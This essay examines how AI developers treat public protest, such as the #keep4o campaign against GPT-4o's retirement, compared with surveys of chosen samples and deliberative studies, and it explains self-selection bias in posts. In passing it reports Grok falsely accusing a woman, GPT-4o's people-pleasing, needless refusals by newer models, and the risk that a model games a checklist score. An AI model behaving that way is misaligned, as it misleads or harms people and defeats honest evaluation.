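Users protested again after GPT-4o returned. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Users responded with a new petition asking OpenAI to stop passing off other models as GPT-4o, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

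On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice after Altman had promised plenty. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered a choice of base styles, such as Friendly, and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI considered the transition complete because these options were in place and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

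The protesters disputed what the 0.1% meant. Free users could not select GPT-4o, and protesters argued in a petition of 2 February that ChatGPT kept moving people to GPT-5, so that those who wanted the old model had to switch back by hand. If one user in 20 paid (an assumed share), then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. ChatGPT already had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people. The protesters lacked the figures needed to settle the dispute, which OpenAI had.

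A petition to keep the model, begun in April 2025, passed 20,000 signatures after the announcement, but OpenAI did not change its plan. It removed GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT accounts on 13 February, though business and education customers kept it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI. On 17 February the company also withdrew the API version that matched the later ChatGPT model. Developers could still use fixed versions through the API, but these predated the changes of early 2025. On 28 February more than 30 people held a vigil with several hundred paper cranes outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

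By October the older petition had 23,930 signatures, but the protesters were asking for less than before. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group had called on OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least promise not to delete them. 量子位 reports that OpenAI had not replied. The company has since scheduled the last two fixed versions of the main GPT-4o model to shut down in the API on 14 January 2027.

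### What users knew

Wu argues for listening to protesters because the company and its users have different information. The company knows how a model performs on average, while a user knows how a change affects one kind of work. An update can therefore improve average performance and still make some people worse off. OpenAI has conceded part of this in its notes on the March 2026 model released in response to complaints about needless refusals. The notes describe faults of tone and conversational flow as problems that "don't always show up in benchmarks".

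Users can notice a real change and still describe it wrongly. Many protesters wrote that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by running GPT-4o and two smaller, newer OpenAI models through 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each. A language model scored all 2,100 answers from 1 to 10. Empathy averaged 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But the newer models were better at recognising a crisis and worse at holding back advice that should come from a professional. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had felt this shift and called it a loss of empathy.

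The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The system prompt told every model to "be warm", which could easily have hidden the difference that users were complaining about. Neither of the newer models was the full GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. All three models also scored close to the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference to appear. And the scores cannot show whether a person who had talked to GPT-4o every night for a year would find its successor colder. But because a protest is better evidence that people have lost something than of what they have lost, the study does give a developer good reason to find out what has changed before trying to restore "empathy".

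### Three different demands

The protesters wanted several things. Some wanted OpenAI to keep GPT-4o as an option. Others complained that GPT-5 was cold, which amounted to asking OpenAI to change the default model for everyone. Others wanted the company to consult users, or at least explain itself, before making such decisions.

Wu's larger collection of posts gives a rough idea of what users demanded. It contains 61,846 original #keep4o posts, in 38 languages, from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 27,560 posts that made an explicit demand, 42% asked for access to GPT-4o, 46% asked OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility, and 20% asked for more control over which model they used. Many posts made more than one demand. Wu has no category for making GPT-5 friendlier. The nearest one, at 21%, covers objections to rerouting, safety mechanisms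 and other interference with a model's behaviour. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the posts, and Wu has not yet tested how reliably it recognised demands.

The case for acting on public protest is strongest when people ask to keep an option. They know best which model they prefer, and granting the request doesn't change other people's conversations. They are asking only for themselves, so it hardly matters whether they are typical users. If 50,000 people want an old model, the company can count them, estimate the cost and charge them for it.

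Keeping an old model available still takes computing capacity and staff time, and OpenAI said that retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people use. Keeping a model is also harder to defend if it harms the people who want it, which is a separate dispute. But OpenAI could keep the model without offering it to everyone. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has released for as long as the company exists, and when it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users. Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, reports that companies almost never delete a retired model completely, so a promise not to delete GPT-4o would probably require little extra from OpenAI.

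Publishing the weights is a much bigger request, because OpenAI could never take them back. The coalition points out that OpenAI's August 2024 safety report rated GPT-4o as low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action. Those ratings came before the March 2025 version the coalition wants, and they do not cover emotional reliance, which worries many of the model's critics.

A demand to change the default is much harder to justify by protest alone. A new default reaches hundreds of millions of people, most of whom have said nothing in public about the model's tone. Whether the change does more good than harm depends on how many people gain, how many lose, and by how much. Posts under #keep4o give some information about those who would gain from a warmer model, but almost none about those who would find it irritating. Altman seemed aware of the second group. In a post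 quoted by The Independent, he wrote that he wanted GPT-5 to be warmer but "not as annoying (to most users)" as GPT-4o. The warmer version met a backlash of its own, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*.

OpenAI has kept adjusting the tone since. It made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026, then more "measured and grounded" in February. In March it cut back the teasing phrases at the end of GPT-5.3 Instant's answers, and in May it made GPT-5.5 Instant more natural in everyday conversation. Some of these changes may be plain improvements, but no single tone will suit everyone. Settings for style and warmth are a better answer to this kind of complaint, because people can ask for an option instead of a change to everyone's model. But the company must still choose a default, many people never change their settings,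 and for someone like Rui's user, a friendlier GPT-5 is still a different model.

The case for consultation falls between the other two. People whose work depends on a model have a good claim to advance notice of its removal and to have their objections considered. Platformer recommended at least several months' notice, except where a model could cause catastrophic harm. Wu wants developers to ask users about their experience before a major change, not only after the controversy. Consulting people commits the company to much less than obeying them, and by asking in July 2025 it might have learned what it found out in August. The protesters have a claim to be consulted, but so do other users, and so may people who never use ChatGPT but are affected by it.

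### Rewarding the loudest

The usual objection to giving in to public reaction is that it rewards volume. If 10,000 angry posts bring back a model, the next group will try to produce 20,000, and an organised campaign could do so without many real supporters. People with an equally serious problem but no campaign will lose out. The company may also become reluctant to make any change that a vocal group dislikes, including changes that improve safety.

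The history of GPT-4o only partly bears this out. OpenAI gave way within a day in August 2025, and the campaign continued for more than a year afterwards, perhaps because that early success encouraged its supporters. But the volume of posts alone did not determine the outcome, since #keep4o posts peaked around the model's retirement in February 2026 and OpenAI did not give way. By then it had new models and settings to offer, and a usage figure that it considered decisive.

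The second decision shows what is wrong with ignoring protest. OpenAI decided what counted as an adequate replacement, chose the usage figure and set the date, and nobody outside the company could check its reasoning. A developer that dismisses public pressure on principle becomes the only judge of decisions in which it has a financial interest.

A company that wants to discount users' protests as a sign that a model is unsafe needs separate evidence that the model harmed them. Some critics treat the protest against GPT-4o's retirement as such a sign. VentureBeat reports one critic's argument that the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This may be true of some protesters, but as a general rule it would give a company less reason to listen the more people objected.

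A company can reduce the reward for volume by responding to the reasons people give rather than the number of posts. It can also set rules in advance, so that nobody has to start a campaign to get reasonable treatment. OpenAI has done this for the businesses and programmers who use its API, promising them at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to move faster. However, the last two versions of GPT-4o, whose shutdown OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026, are getting only three months. In ChatGPT, the notice has varied by model. In May 2026, OpenAI gave users 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5.

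## The case for asking a chosen sample of people instead

The people who posted under #keep4o chose to do so, and from their posts OpenAI learned much less about users who preferred GPT-5 or didn't care. If that makes posts a poor guide, the public can still help shape a model in another way. The developer can recruit people by a known method, ask them all comparable questions, and publish the answers along with what it did about them. Views gathered this way are usually called collective input.

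A developer that recruits people knows whom it asked and can compare them with the population it cares about. It can also ask people who have no strong feelings or have never used a chatbot. A random sample of only 1,000 people gives percentages accurate to within about three points, whether the population is a town or a continent. Studies rarely get a truly random sample, since most recruit from online panels that people have chosen to join, but they can at least check the panel against census figures.

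### Two early experiments

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, trained a language model on principles from members of the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process, which built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of post-training a model to follow a written list of principles (a constitution). During training, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and these choices supply the reward signal.

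A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. It could not match them by race because its tools did not track race. The researchers also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add statements for others to vote on. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything a constitution could not bring about, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

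The researchers did not simply choose the most popular statements. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and each statement received a score called group-aware consensus:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree with *s* | group A) × P(agree with *s* | group B)

Suppose group A is twice the size of group B. If everyone in A and 65% of B agree with a statement, 88% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.65. A statement with 86% support in both groups is slightly less popular overall but scores 0.74. Only the second would have entered the constitution, because the cut-off was 0.723. The researchers chose that cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

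*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which is otherwise favourable, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is a little unfair, since the smaller group could block a principle that most participants wanted. But the score protects only the groups that the software finds. Blind participants, for example, would probably have been split between the two groups, and their objections would hardly have changed either percentage. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that the process offers no formal guarantees and ignores established results on how to combine votes. It proposes treating the choice of principles as an election with several winners, for which theorists have worked out fairness conditions. One such condition is that a large enough group of like-minded voters should get some of what it wants.

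The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, the public one and Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for disabled people, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The models did equally well at mathematics and general knowledge. The public model was less biased on all nine dimensions of a test for social stereotypes. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful but slightly preferred Anthropic's for harmlessness, a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

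On questions from opinion polls, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less similar to Americans' answers than the other model's were, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because participants had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion. It was more forthcoming on factual questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. These participants wanted a model that was fair to their opinions, and a developer that looked only at the opinions people express online could easily mistake that for wanting a model that shares them.

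The experimental model never became a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. Participants were not asked what a model should do when two of their principles conflict, so the model was left to resolve those conflicts itself.

An American sample can't reveal disagreements between countries. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues tried to record them in PRISM, a dataset published in 2024. They surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a chatbot. The participants then talked to 21 language models and rated the answers. The researchers linked each rating to the participant's profile instead of combining the ratings into one rulebook, so that anyone using the data could decide whose preferences to count. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which reviews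 eight participatory projects, cites PRISM's result as evidence that cultures disagree about how a model should behave. Anyone who surveys the whole world therefore still has to decide how much people in one country should influence a model used in another.

### OpenAI's study of August 2025

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the company's existing rules, the Model Spec, with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands and India. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

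The researchers showed people invented chatbot requests for which the ideal answer was debatable, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. They didn't ask anyone to read the Model Spec. Each request came with four answers, three written by a model to reflect different views of the ideal answer and one by GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four and explained why. They also rated ready-made criteria for a good answer and could write their own. Each person did this for between 5 and 20 requests.

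OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and instructed it to rank the same four answers by applying the Spec. OpenAI called this the Model Spec Ranker. On average, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds. If it counts pairs of answers, flipping a coin would produce 50% agreement. The ranker also had to interpret vague rules, and OpenAI warns that a different model might interpret them differently. The ranker's earlier training had included data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from what it had already learned about what people like rather than from the Spec.

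Agreement was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and reran the ranker with each one to see whether agreement improved. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that, in one conversation, participants would want the model to pick up an indirect hint of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. The second method depends on a researcher reading the explanations, which isn't possible with a million people.

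The proposals then went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) quotes the Spec's wording before and after OpenAI adopted one of them, which clarified an existing policy. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, with the same exception, and adds that the rule applies to any topic, politician, party or campaign.

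Two other proposals would have changed what the models do. Many participants wanted more political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI turned this down because of the risk of large-scale individual political targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its earlier intentions, but deferred it until it had done more research and product work.

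OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content is reasonable, and does not by itself show that the company listened to participants only when it already agreed with them. Someone ranking answers to a single request sees one person getting help with one message, while the danger comes from a campaign that sends millions of different ones. OpenAI also acknowledges that participants judged erotica without having to weigh it against children's safety or emotional reliance.

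Later events suggest that the survey settled little about the erotica proposal. In October 2025 OpenAI said that it would allow such content, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told critics that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025). By March 2026 the company had retreated, for reasons unrelated to what the public wanted. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) reports that the feature had run into technical problems in testing, including trouble removing references to bestiality and incest, and that OpenAI was now concentrating on business tools and revenue.

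The study has other limits, most of which OpenAI lists itself. A thousand people is a small sample for a product used worldwide, especially when divided among 19 countries. In a country where few people read English, those who do are probably better educated than average. The researchers chose the requests in advance, which limited what participants could disagree about. They also never showed the final proposals to the participants, who might not have recognised their own views in them. They could easily have done so, because 685 participants came back for a follow-up study.

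### The reasons behind the rankings

A ranking shows which answer someone preferred but not why. The follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), used the criteria that participants had rated and written in the original study. For each request, participants had scored six ready-made criteria, and any they added themselves, from −10 for something the answer should avoid to 10 for something it should do. Language models filtered out unusable entries, leaving about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. Many conflict with each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion ruled out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another called for the Islamic context.

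OpenAI released the full collection and a short version, which keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each request. In the short version, an answer's score is the share of the criteria it meets. In the full collection, each criterion the answer meets adds its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of its number of raters. A criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with a single rater and the same average. The answer's score is its total divided by the highest possible total.

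To test whether the scores predict people's preferences, the researchers had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the requests. The higher-scoring answer won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the scores matched the combined ranking for about three pairs in four. The group's preferences are easier to predict than any one member's because individual differences partly cancel out.

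Hitzig and colleagues used the scores to compare five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The lowest score went to an internal version that complies more often with harmful requests. They recommend CoVal mainly for diagnosis and research, and report no change to a released model. They warn that a model trained to maximise the score could learn to work through a checklist superficially, or pick up harmful criteria from the participants.

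The short version is also designed to favour the most common views in the sample. One parent asked for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The short version required the answer to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would agree, but a parent who doesn't may wonder why a panel of strangers, even a representative one, should decide what advice they get.

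### Larger samples and longer discussions

Several newer projects involve far more people or give them more time to think, but are less connected to any particular model. In November and December 2025, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic. YouGov set quotas in each state for age, gender, education and race, and weighted the answers to match the population. Anthropic (2026) reports a national margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, which accounts for chance but not for any differences between people who join YouGov's panel and people who don't.

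Job loss worried 64% of respondents, more than any other harm. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 43% for independent experts. This is awkward for company-run consultation, because few of the people consulted trust the company to use their advice well.

Therapy and relief from loneliness were among the least popular hopes for AI. Someone who had read only the #keep4o posts would probably have guessed otherwise. But respondents could choose only three hopes from a list of 17, so the result measures how many people put companionship near the top, not how much it matters to those who did. Anthropic linked the findings to its policy proposals for governments, such as compulsory safety testing, and announced no change to Claude.

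Anthropic also had an AI system interview Claude users about their hopes and fears in December 2025. *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, from The Next Web, reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries answered within seven days. That is more than one and a half times as many people as the YouGov survey reached, but all of them used Claude. The smaller YouGov survey is better evidence on how AI should affect people who don't use it.

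Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab used fewer people and more discussion. In November 2025 it brought together 503 people from the United States and India to consider AI agents, systems that can plan and act for a user. *People Shaping AI* describes the method, called deliberative polling. Participants received briefing materials that outside academics and nonprofits had checked for balance, put questions to experts, and talked in small groups online. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of using them for medical and financial tasks, but in discussion they were open to this with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completed an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing. A ranking of four finished responses can't express such conditions, so OpenAI's participants could state them only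 in their written explanations and criteria.

The companies involved included Meta, Microsoft and Cohere, a developer of AI for businesses. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, responded that the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, praised the collaboration. Neither mentioned any change their company would make.

### Advice without power

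Critics use the term "participation-washing" for consultations that make a company look responsive without giving participants any influence. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) repeats a warning that a show of inclusion can hide cheap or unpaid labour, and *RelAItionship Building* (2025) adds the charge that such projects manufacture consent for undemocratic decisions. *ONION* (2025) borrows an earlier work's distinction between participation as work, as consultation and as justice. All the projects above are consultation, meaning that people give their views but decide nothing. OpenAI's participants also did some work, because their rankings became a dataset that other researchers can use.

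Better consultation procedures may not help. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) draws on earlier studies to argue that adding more stakeholders doesn't change the conditions in which decisions are made. Researchers keep noticing this problem and proposing better consultations, but the same institutions keep control. *Living constitutions* (2026) concludes that a commercial developer can't claim democratic legitimacy. It proposes that countries write constitutions for their own publicly backed models, with repeated rounds of public participation.

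The record so far gives these critics a good deal of support. In each project, the organisers chose the population, the questions and the method of counting, and a company then decided what to do. The known effects on deployed models or their rules are one principle for Claude and some revisions to the Model Spec.

The organisers reply that it would be worse to let a small team at the company decide everything without collective input. Huang and colleagues argue that every participant had an equal chance to propose and vote, and that people may accept principles they disagree with if the procedure was fair. They also published their data and a list of their subjective choices so that others could criticise them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes an attempt to close the gap between opinion and action, in which the organisation gathers views from around the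 world, turns them into tests that developers and governments can run on models, and then asks the public again. *Positive Alignment* supports the organisers, calling initiatives of this kind "the clearest pipelines from public deliberation to model steering" that now exist.

Even the clearest available process for using public input can give the public little influence over a model. But OpenAI did limit its own freedom slightly by publishing the proposals from its study that it had rejected or postponed. Outsiders could then dispute its reasons and notice when it reversed its position on erotica. A company that reacts to complaints on social media never has to say which ones it considered and dismissed. Critics would have less to object to if a developer committed before a study to adopt certain kinds of results or explain publicly why it hadn't. OpenAI instead decided what to adopt in an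 internal review after the results were in.

### What samples do well, and what they miss

Asking a sample of users would have been the best way to settle at least one of OpenAI's problems in August 2025. The company made GPT-5 warmer without knowing how many people would dislike the new tone. It could have shown 1,000 users the same answers in two or three tones and asked which they preferred. People can judge tone from an example, and each person's opinion would have counted once.

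OpenAI published its collective alignment study on 27 August, 20 days after withdrawing GPT-4o. Participants could not have warned the company about the coming protest, because the researchers had built the requests around sections of the Model Spec, which covers how a model should behave, not which models stay available. Participants also judged answers that the researchers had prepared beforehand, so in a similar study of Claude that month they would not have come across the misrouted requests or stray Thai characters that real users were reporting.

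Open questions help somewhat. Participants in Anthropic's experiment added hundreds of statements that the organisers hadn't thought of. But those statements were about how a chatbot should behave in general, and people are unlikely to propose a rule against a fault they have never seen.

Random samples can also miss small groups. OpenAI said in January 2026 that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. A random sample of 1,000 ChatGPT users would include one of them on average, and more than a third of samples that size would include none. Even a survey as large as YouGov's would find only about 50. To hear from a small group, a developer has to know that the group exists and recruit its members deliberately.

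Asking a chosen sample of people can also take months. OpenAI was already running pilot studies with around 1,000 people in February 2025, six months before it published its results. Collecting the answers need not take long, since Anthropic's interviews took seven days. Most of the time goes on analysis and approval. YouGov finished its survey on 11 December, and Anthropic published the results the following June.

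Even if a sample persuades OpenAI to adopt a rule, its models may not always follow it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering the text-based parts of the Spec, with GPT-5 Thinking as the judge. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, partly because the older models were trained before some of the rules existed. The scores don't reflect how common or important each situation is.

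### Letting posts choose the questions

Public posts reveal problems that nobody at the company had thought of, but a chosen sample is better for finding out how many people want each solution. An obvious proposal is to use the posts to decide what to ask, then put those questions to a sample.

The developer would first sort complaints into plain faults and disputes about what the model should do. Faults, such as stray Thai characters in an English answer, would go straight to engineers. For each dispute, staff would write several requests that reproduce it, along with a range of answers that includes the model's current one. A chosen sample of people would rank the answers without knowing which one the model currently gives, and the developer would publish the results and its decision.

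In the medication example, people in the sample might compare a refusal, a general explanation that ends with advice to ask a pharmacist, and a detailed answer with doses. If 55% of a random sample of 1,000 preferred the general explanation and 25% preferred the refusal, the gap would be too large to attribute to chance. The developer would then know that the angry posts reflected a common preference. It would still need the pharmacist to check whether the explanation was correct, because a popular answer about blood thinners can be wrong.

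No developer appears to have tested this combination from start to finish. OpenAI's account of how it maintains the Model Spec lists public critiques, feedback forms and deliberate efforts to gather democratic input as sources of changes, but describes no procedure for passing a complaint from one to another. Polis does something similar on a smaller scale by letting people vote on statements that others propose. In CoVal, by contrast, participants never saw the criteria that others had written, so each of those criteria was rated only by its author, and nobody can say whether one person's good idea would have won wide support.

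The proposal would make campaigns less rewarding, because ten thousand posts could get a question onto the survey but couldn't determine the answer. An organised group could still crowd out other people's questions, and would gain something just from having its own question asked. The developer could limit this by giving each distinct problem one place on the survey, regardless of how many people had posted about it.

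A survey would also leave a lot of power with whoever writes the questions. "Should users be able to keep a model they depend on?" and "Should the company spend computing power on an old model that few people use?" could both describe the dispute over GPT-4o but would probably get different answers. The developer could let some of the people who complained check the wording before the survey goes out. OpenAI skipped a similar check in 2025, when it did not take its final proposals back to the participants.

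A representative sample is also the wrong group to ask about keeping an old model available, since most of its members would have no stake in the decision. The developer should instead ask the affected users how much they would lose if the model were removed.

The hardest problem is that a survey that takes its questions only from public complaints will miss the concerns of people who don't post, however carefully the developer chooses the sample. The survey should therefore also include problems from private reports and the developer's own tests, as well as questions that members of the sample propose for each other.

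## Whom the posts and reviews speak for

The people who post about a chatbot are a small, self-selected group, and a developer can go wrong by treating them as "the users". They may differ from users who don't post, and a few of them may write a large part of the posts. The model may also affect people who have never used it, and the developer may read only some of the platforms and languages in which people complain. Fixing one of these problems usually does little to fix the others.

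### Four gaps

The accounts in Wu's collection of #keep4o posts amounted to fewer than one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, and nobody knows how many of the rest agreed. It is also hard to tell much about people from their usernames. Surveys are a better source on who speaks up online, because they ask people about themselves. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) reports that in March 2021, people with no more than a high-school education made up 39% of American adults but only 19% of those who answered a health survey on Facebook. Some of the missing people don't use Facebook, and others ignored the invitation. Posting an unprompted complaint takes more initiative than filling in a form, so posters may well be even less typical.

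Some people post far more than others. In Lai's sample of #keep4o posts, the ten busiest accounts wrote more than a quarter. This can happen even when participation is capped. A 2012 election poll on Microsoft's Xbox games console accepted one answer a day from each person, but figures in Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015), *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, imply that about 9% of the participants gave at least a fifth of the answers. A developer can count accounts instead of posts, which works as long as each person has only one account. But the busiest posters may also be the busiest users, and someone who programs with Claude all day will meet more bugs than someone who opens it twice a week. That makes their posts useful for finding faults but a poor guide to what most users want.

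People who don't use a model have even less chance of being heard. In August 2025, fewer than one person in ten worldwide used ChatGPT in a given week. The others might still receive a rejection letter or a school report written by a model, and they can't complain about the model if they don't know about it. In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what appeared to be the same video to a TikTok post from 2021. The X account that Grok linked to her seemed to belong to someone else. A developer that monitored only its own users' complaints would have missed this unless one of those users had noticed it.

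Language and platform also affect whose reactions a developer sees. Lai's sample was entirely in English. In the same week of July 2025, users noticed Grok going on tirades in other languages as well as English. NPR, citing Reuters, noted that Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission and that Turkey had blocked some access to Grok. A government can get a company's attention in any language, but an ordinary Turkish user needs someone at the company to read Turkish posts. Machine translation makes this gap fairly cheap to close. The platform gap is harder to close because many people complain only in private group chats that a developer can't see.

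### Why reviews pile up at the extremes

Product reviews often include many five-star ratings, a smaller number of one-star ratings and few in between. One reason is that people mostly buy or install things they expect to like, so many who would have given a low rating never become customers. The other is that writing a review takes a few minutes, and people who are delighted or furious are more willing to take the time than people who found the product fine.

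The second reason can distort ratings badly by itself. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot app, and 1,000 of them would give it one star, 6,000 three stars and 3,000 five. If one in 20 of the one-star and five-star users write a review, but only one in 200 of the three-star users do, the app store will show 50 one-star reviews, 30 three-star and 150 five-star. Three stars is the most common rating among users but the least common among reviews, and the average rises from 3.4 to about 3.9. If the numbers of one-star and five-star users were swapped, the reviews would lower the average instead.

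In this example, each three-star review represents 200 users, while each one-star review represents only 20. A developer with time to read 50 reviews would learn more about its typical user from the three-star ones.

### How a small bias ruins a large sample

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how far a self-chosen group can mislead. For a chatbot, give every user a 1 if they are unhappy with it and a 0 if they are not. The average over all users is then the share who are unhappy. By the identity in Meng (2018), *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the average among those who post differs from the true one by

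error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here *f* is the share of users who post, and σ is the standard deviation of the opinion, which measures how much users differ from one another. The term ρ is the correlation across all users between posting and being unhappy. If unhappy people are exactly as likely to post as everyone else, ρ is zero and so is the error.

To prove the identity, we assign each user a second number, *R*, which is 1 if they post and 0 if they don't. The average opinion among posters is the average over all users of *R* times the opinion, divided by *f*. Subtracting the true average leaves the covariance between *R* and the opinion, again divided by *f*. A covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing that by *f* gives the middle term of the identity. The proof assumes nothing about why people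 post, but it does assume that their posts report their opinions correctly.

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 5%, or 50 million, are unhappy. If 100,000 users post, and unhappy users are seven times as likely to post as contented ones, then about one in 1,860 unhappy users posts, compared with one in 13,000 contented users. About 26,900 of the posters are unhappy and 73,100 are contented. Someone judging by the posts alone would conclude that 27% of users were unhappy, which is 22 percentage points too high.

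In the identity, *f* is 0.0001, so the middle term is almost exactly 100. The standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.218. An error of 0.219 therefore requires a correlation of about 0.01. Researchers in most fields would dismiss a correlation that small, but here the middle term multiplies it by 100.

Meng also gives a formula for the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate, *f*/((1 − *f*)ρ²). In this example it comes to about one, so the posts of 100,000 people estimate the unhappy share about as well as a single user picked at random. The comparison uses the mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors. A single user can only suggest that 0% or 100% of users are unhappy. That estimate would usually be off by 5 points, but one time in 20 it would be off by 95. By this measure, the single user's typical error is 21.8 points and the posters' is 21.9.

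A bigger protest would not improve the estimate. If ten million people posted and unhappy users were still seven times as likely to post as the rest, 27% of the posters would still be unhappy. (The middle term falls to about 10, but the correlation rises to 0.1.) The developer would be more confident in the same wrong number, because the usual margin of error, which allows only for chance, would shrink from about 0.3 percentage points to 0.03.

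A developer that knew unhappy users were seven times as likely to post as other users could correct for the difference. But it can't learn this ratio from the posts, because everyone in the data has posted. If 27% of posters are unhappy, a ratio of three to one would mean that 11% of all users are unhappy, while a ratio of 15 to one would mean that 2.4% are. To find the ratio, the developer would still have to recruit a sample that includes people who haven't posted.

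Tracking changes in opinion is safer than estimating its level, but only if the posting rates of unhappy and other users stay in the same ratio. If a news story made unhappy users 14 times as likely to post as others, instead of seven times, their share of posters would rise from 27% to 42% even if nobody changed their mind. Polls in the 2012 US presidential campaign had this problem. *The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, found that campaign events changed who answered the polls more than how people intended to vote.

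### The vaccination surveys

Calculating ρ requires knowing the true answer, which is normally unavailable but becomes known after an election. Meng estimated that in a large survey before the 2016 US election, the correlation between taking part and reporting support for Donald Trump was about −0.005. With a correlation that size, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

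COVID-19 vaccination provided another test, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted the doses. Bradley and colleagues compared the official count of adults who had received a first dose with estimates from three online surveys. The Facebook survey had about 250,000 responses a week, a Census Bureau survey had about 75,000 in each round, and a poll by Axios and the research firm Ipsos had about 1,000. By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey put the share of vaccinated adults 17 percentage points too high and the Census survey put it 14 points too high. The Axios-Ipsos poll was 4.2 points off. In April, the Facebook survey's estimate was only about as accurate as one expected from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

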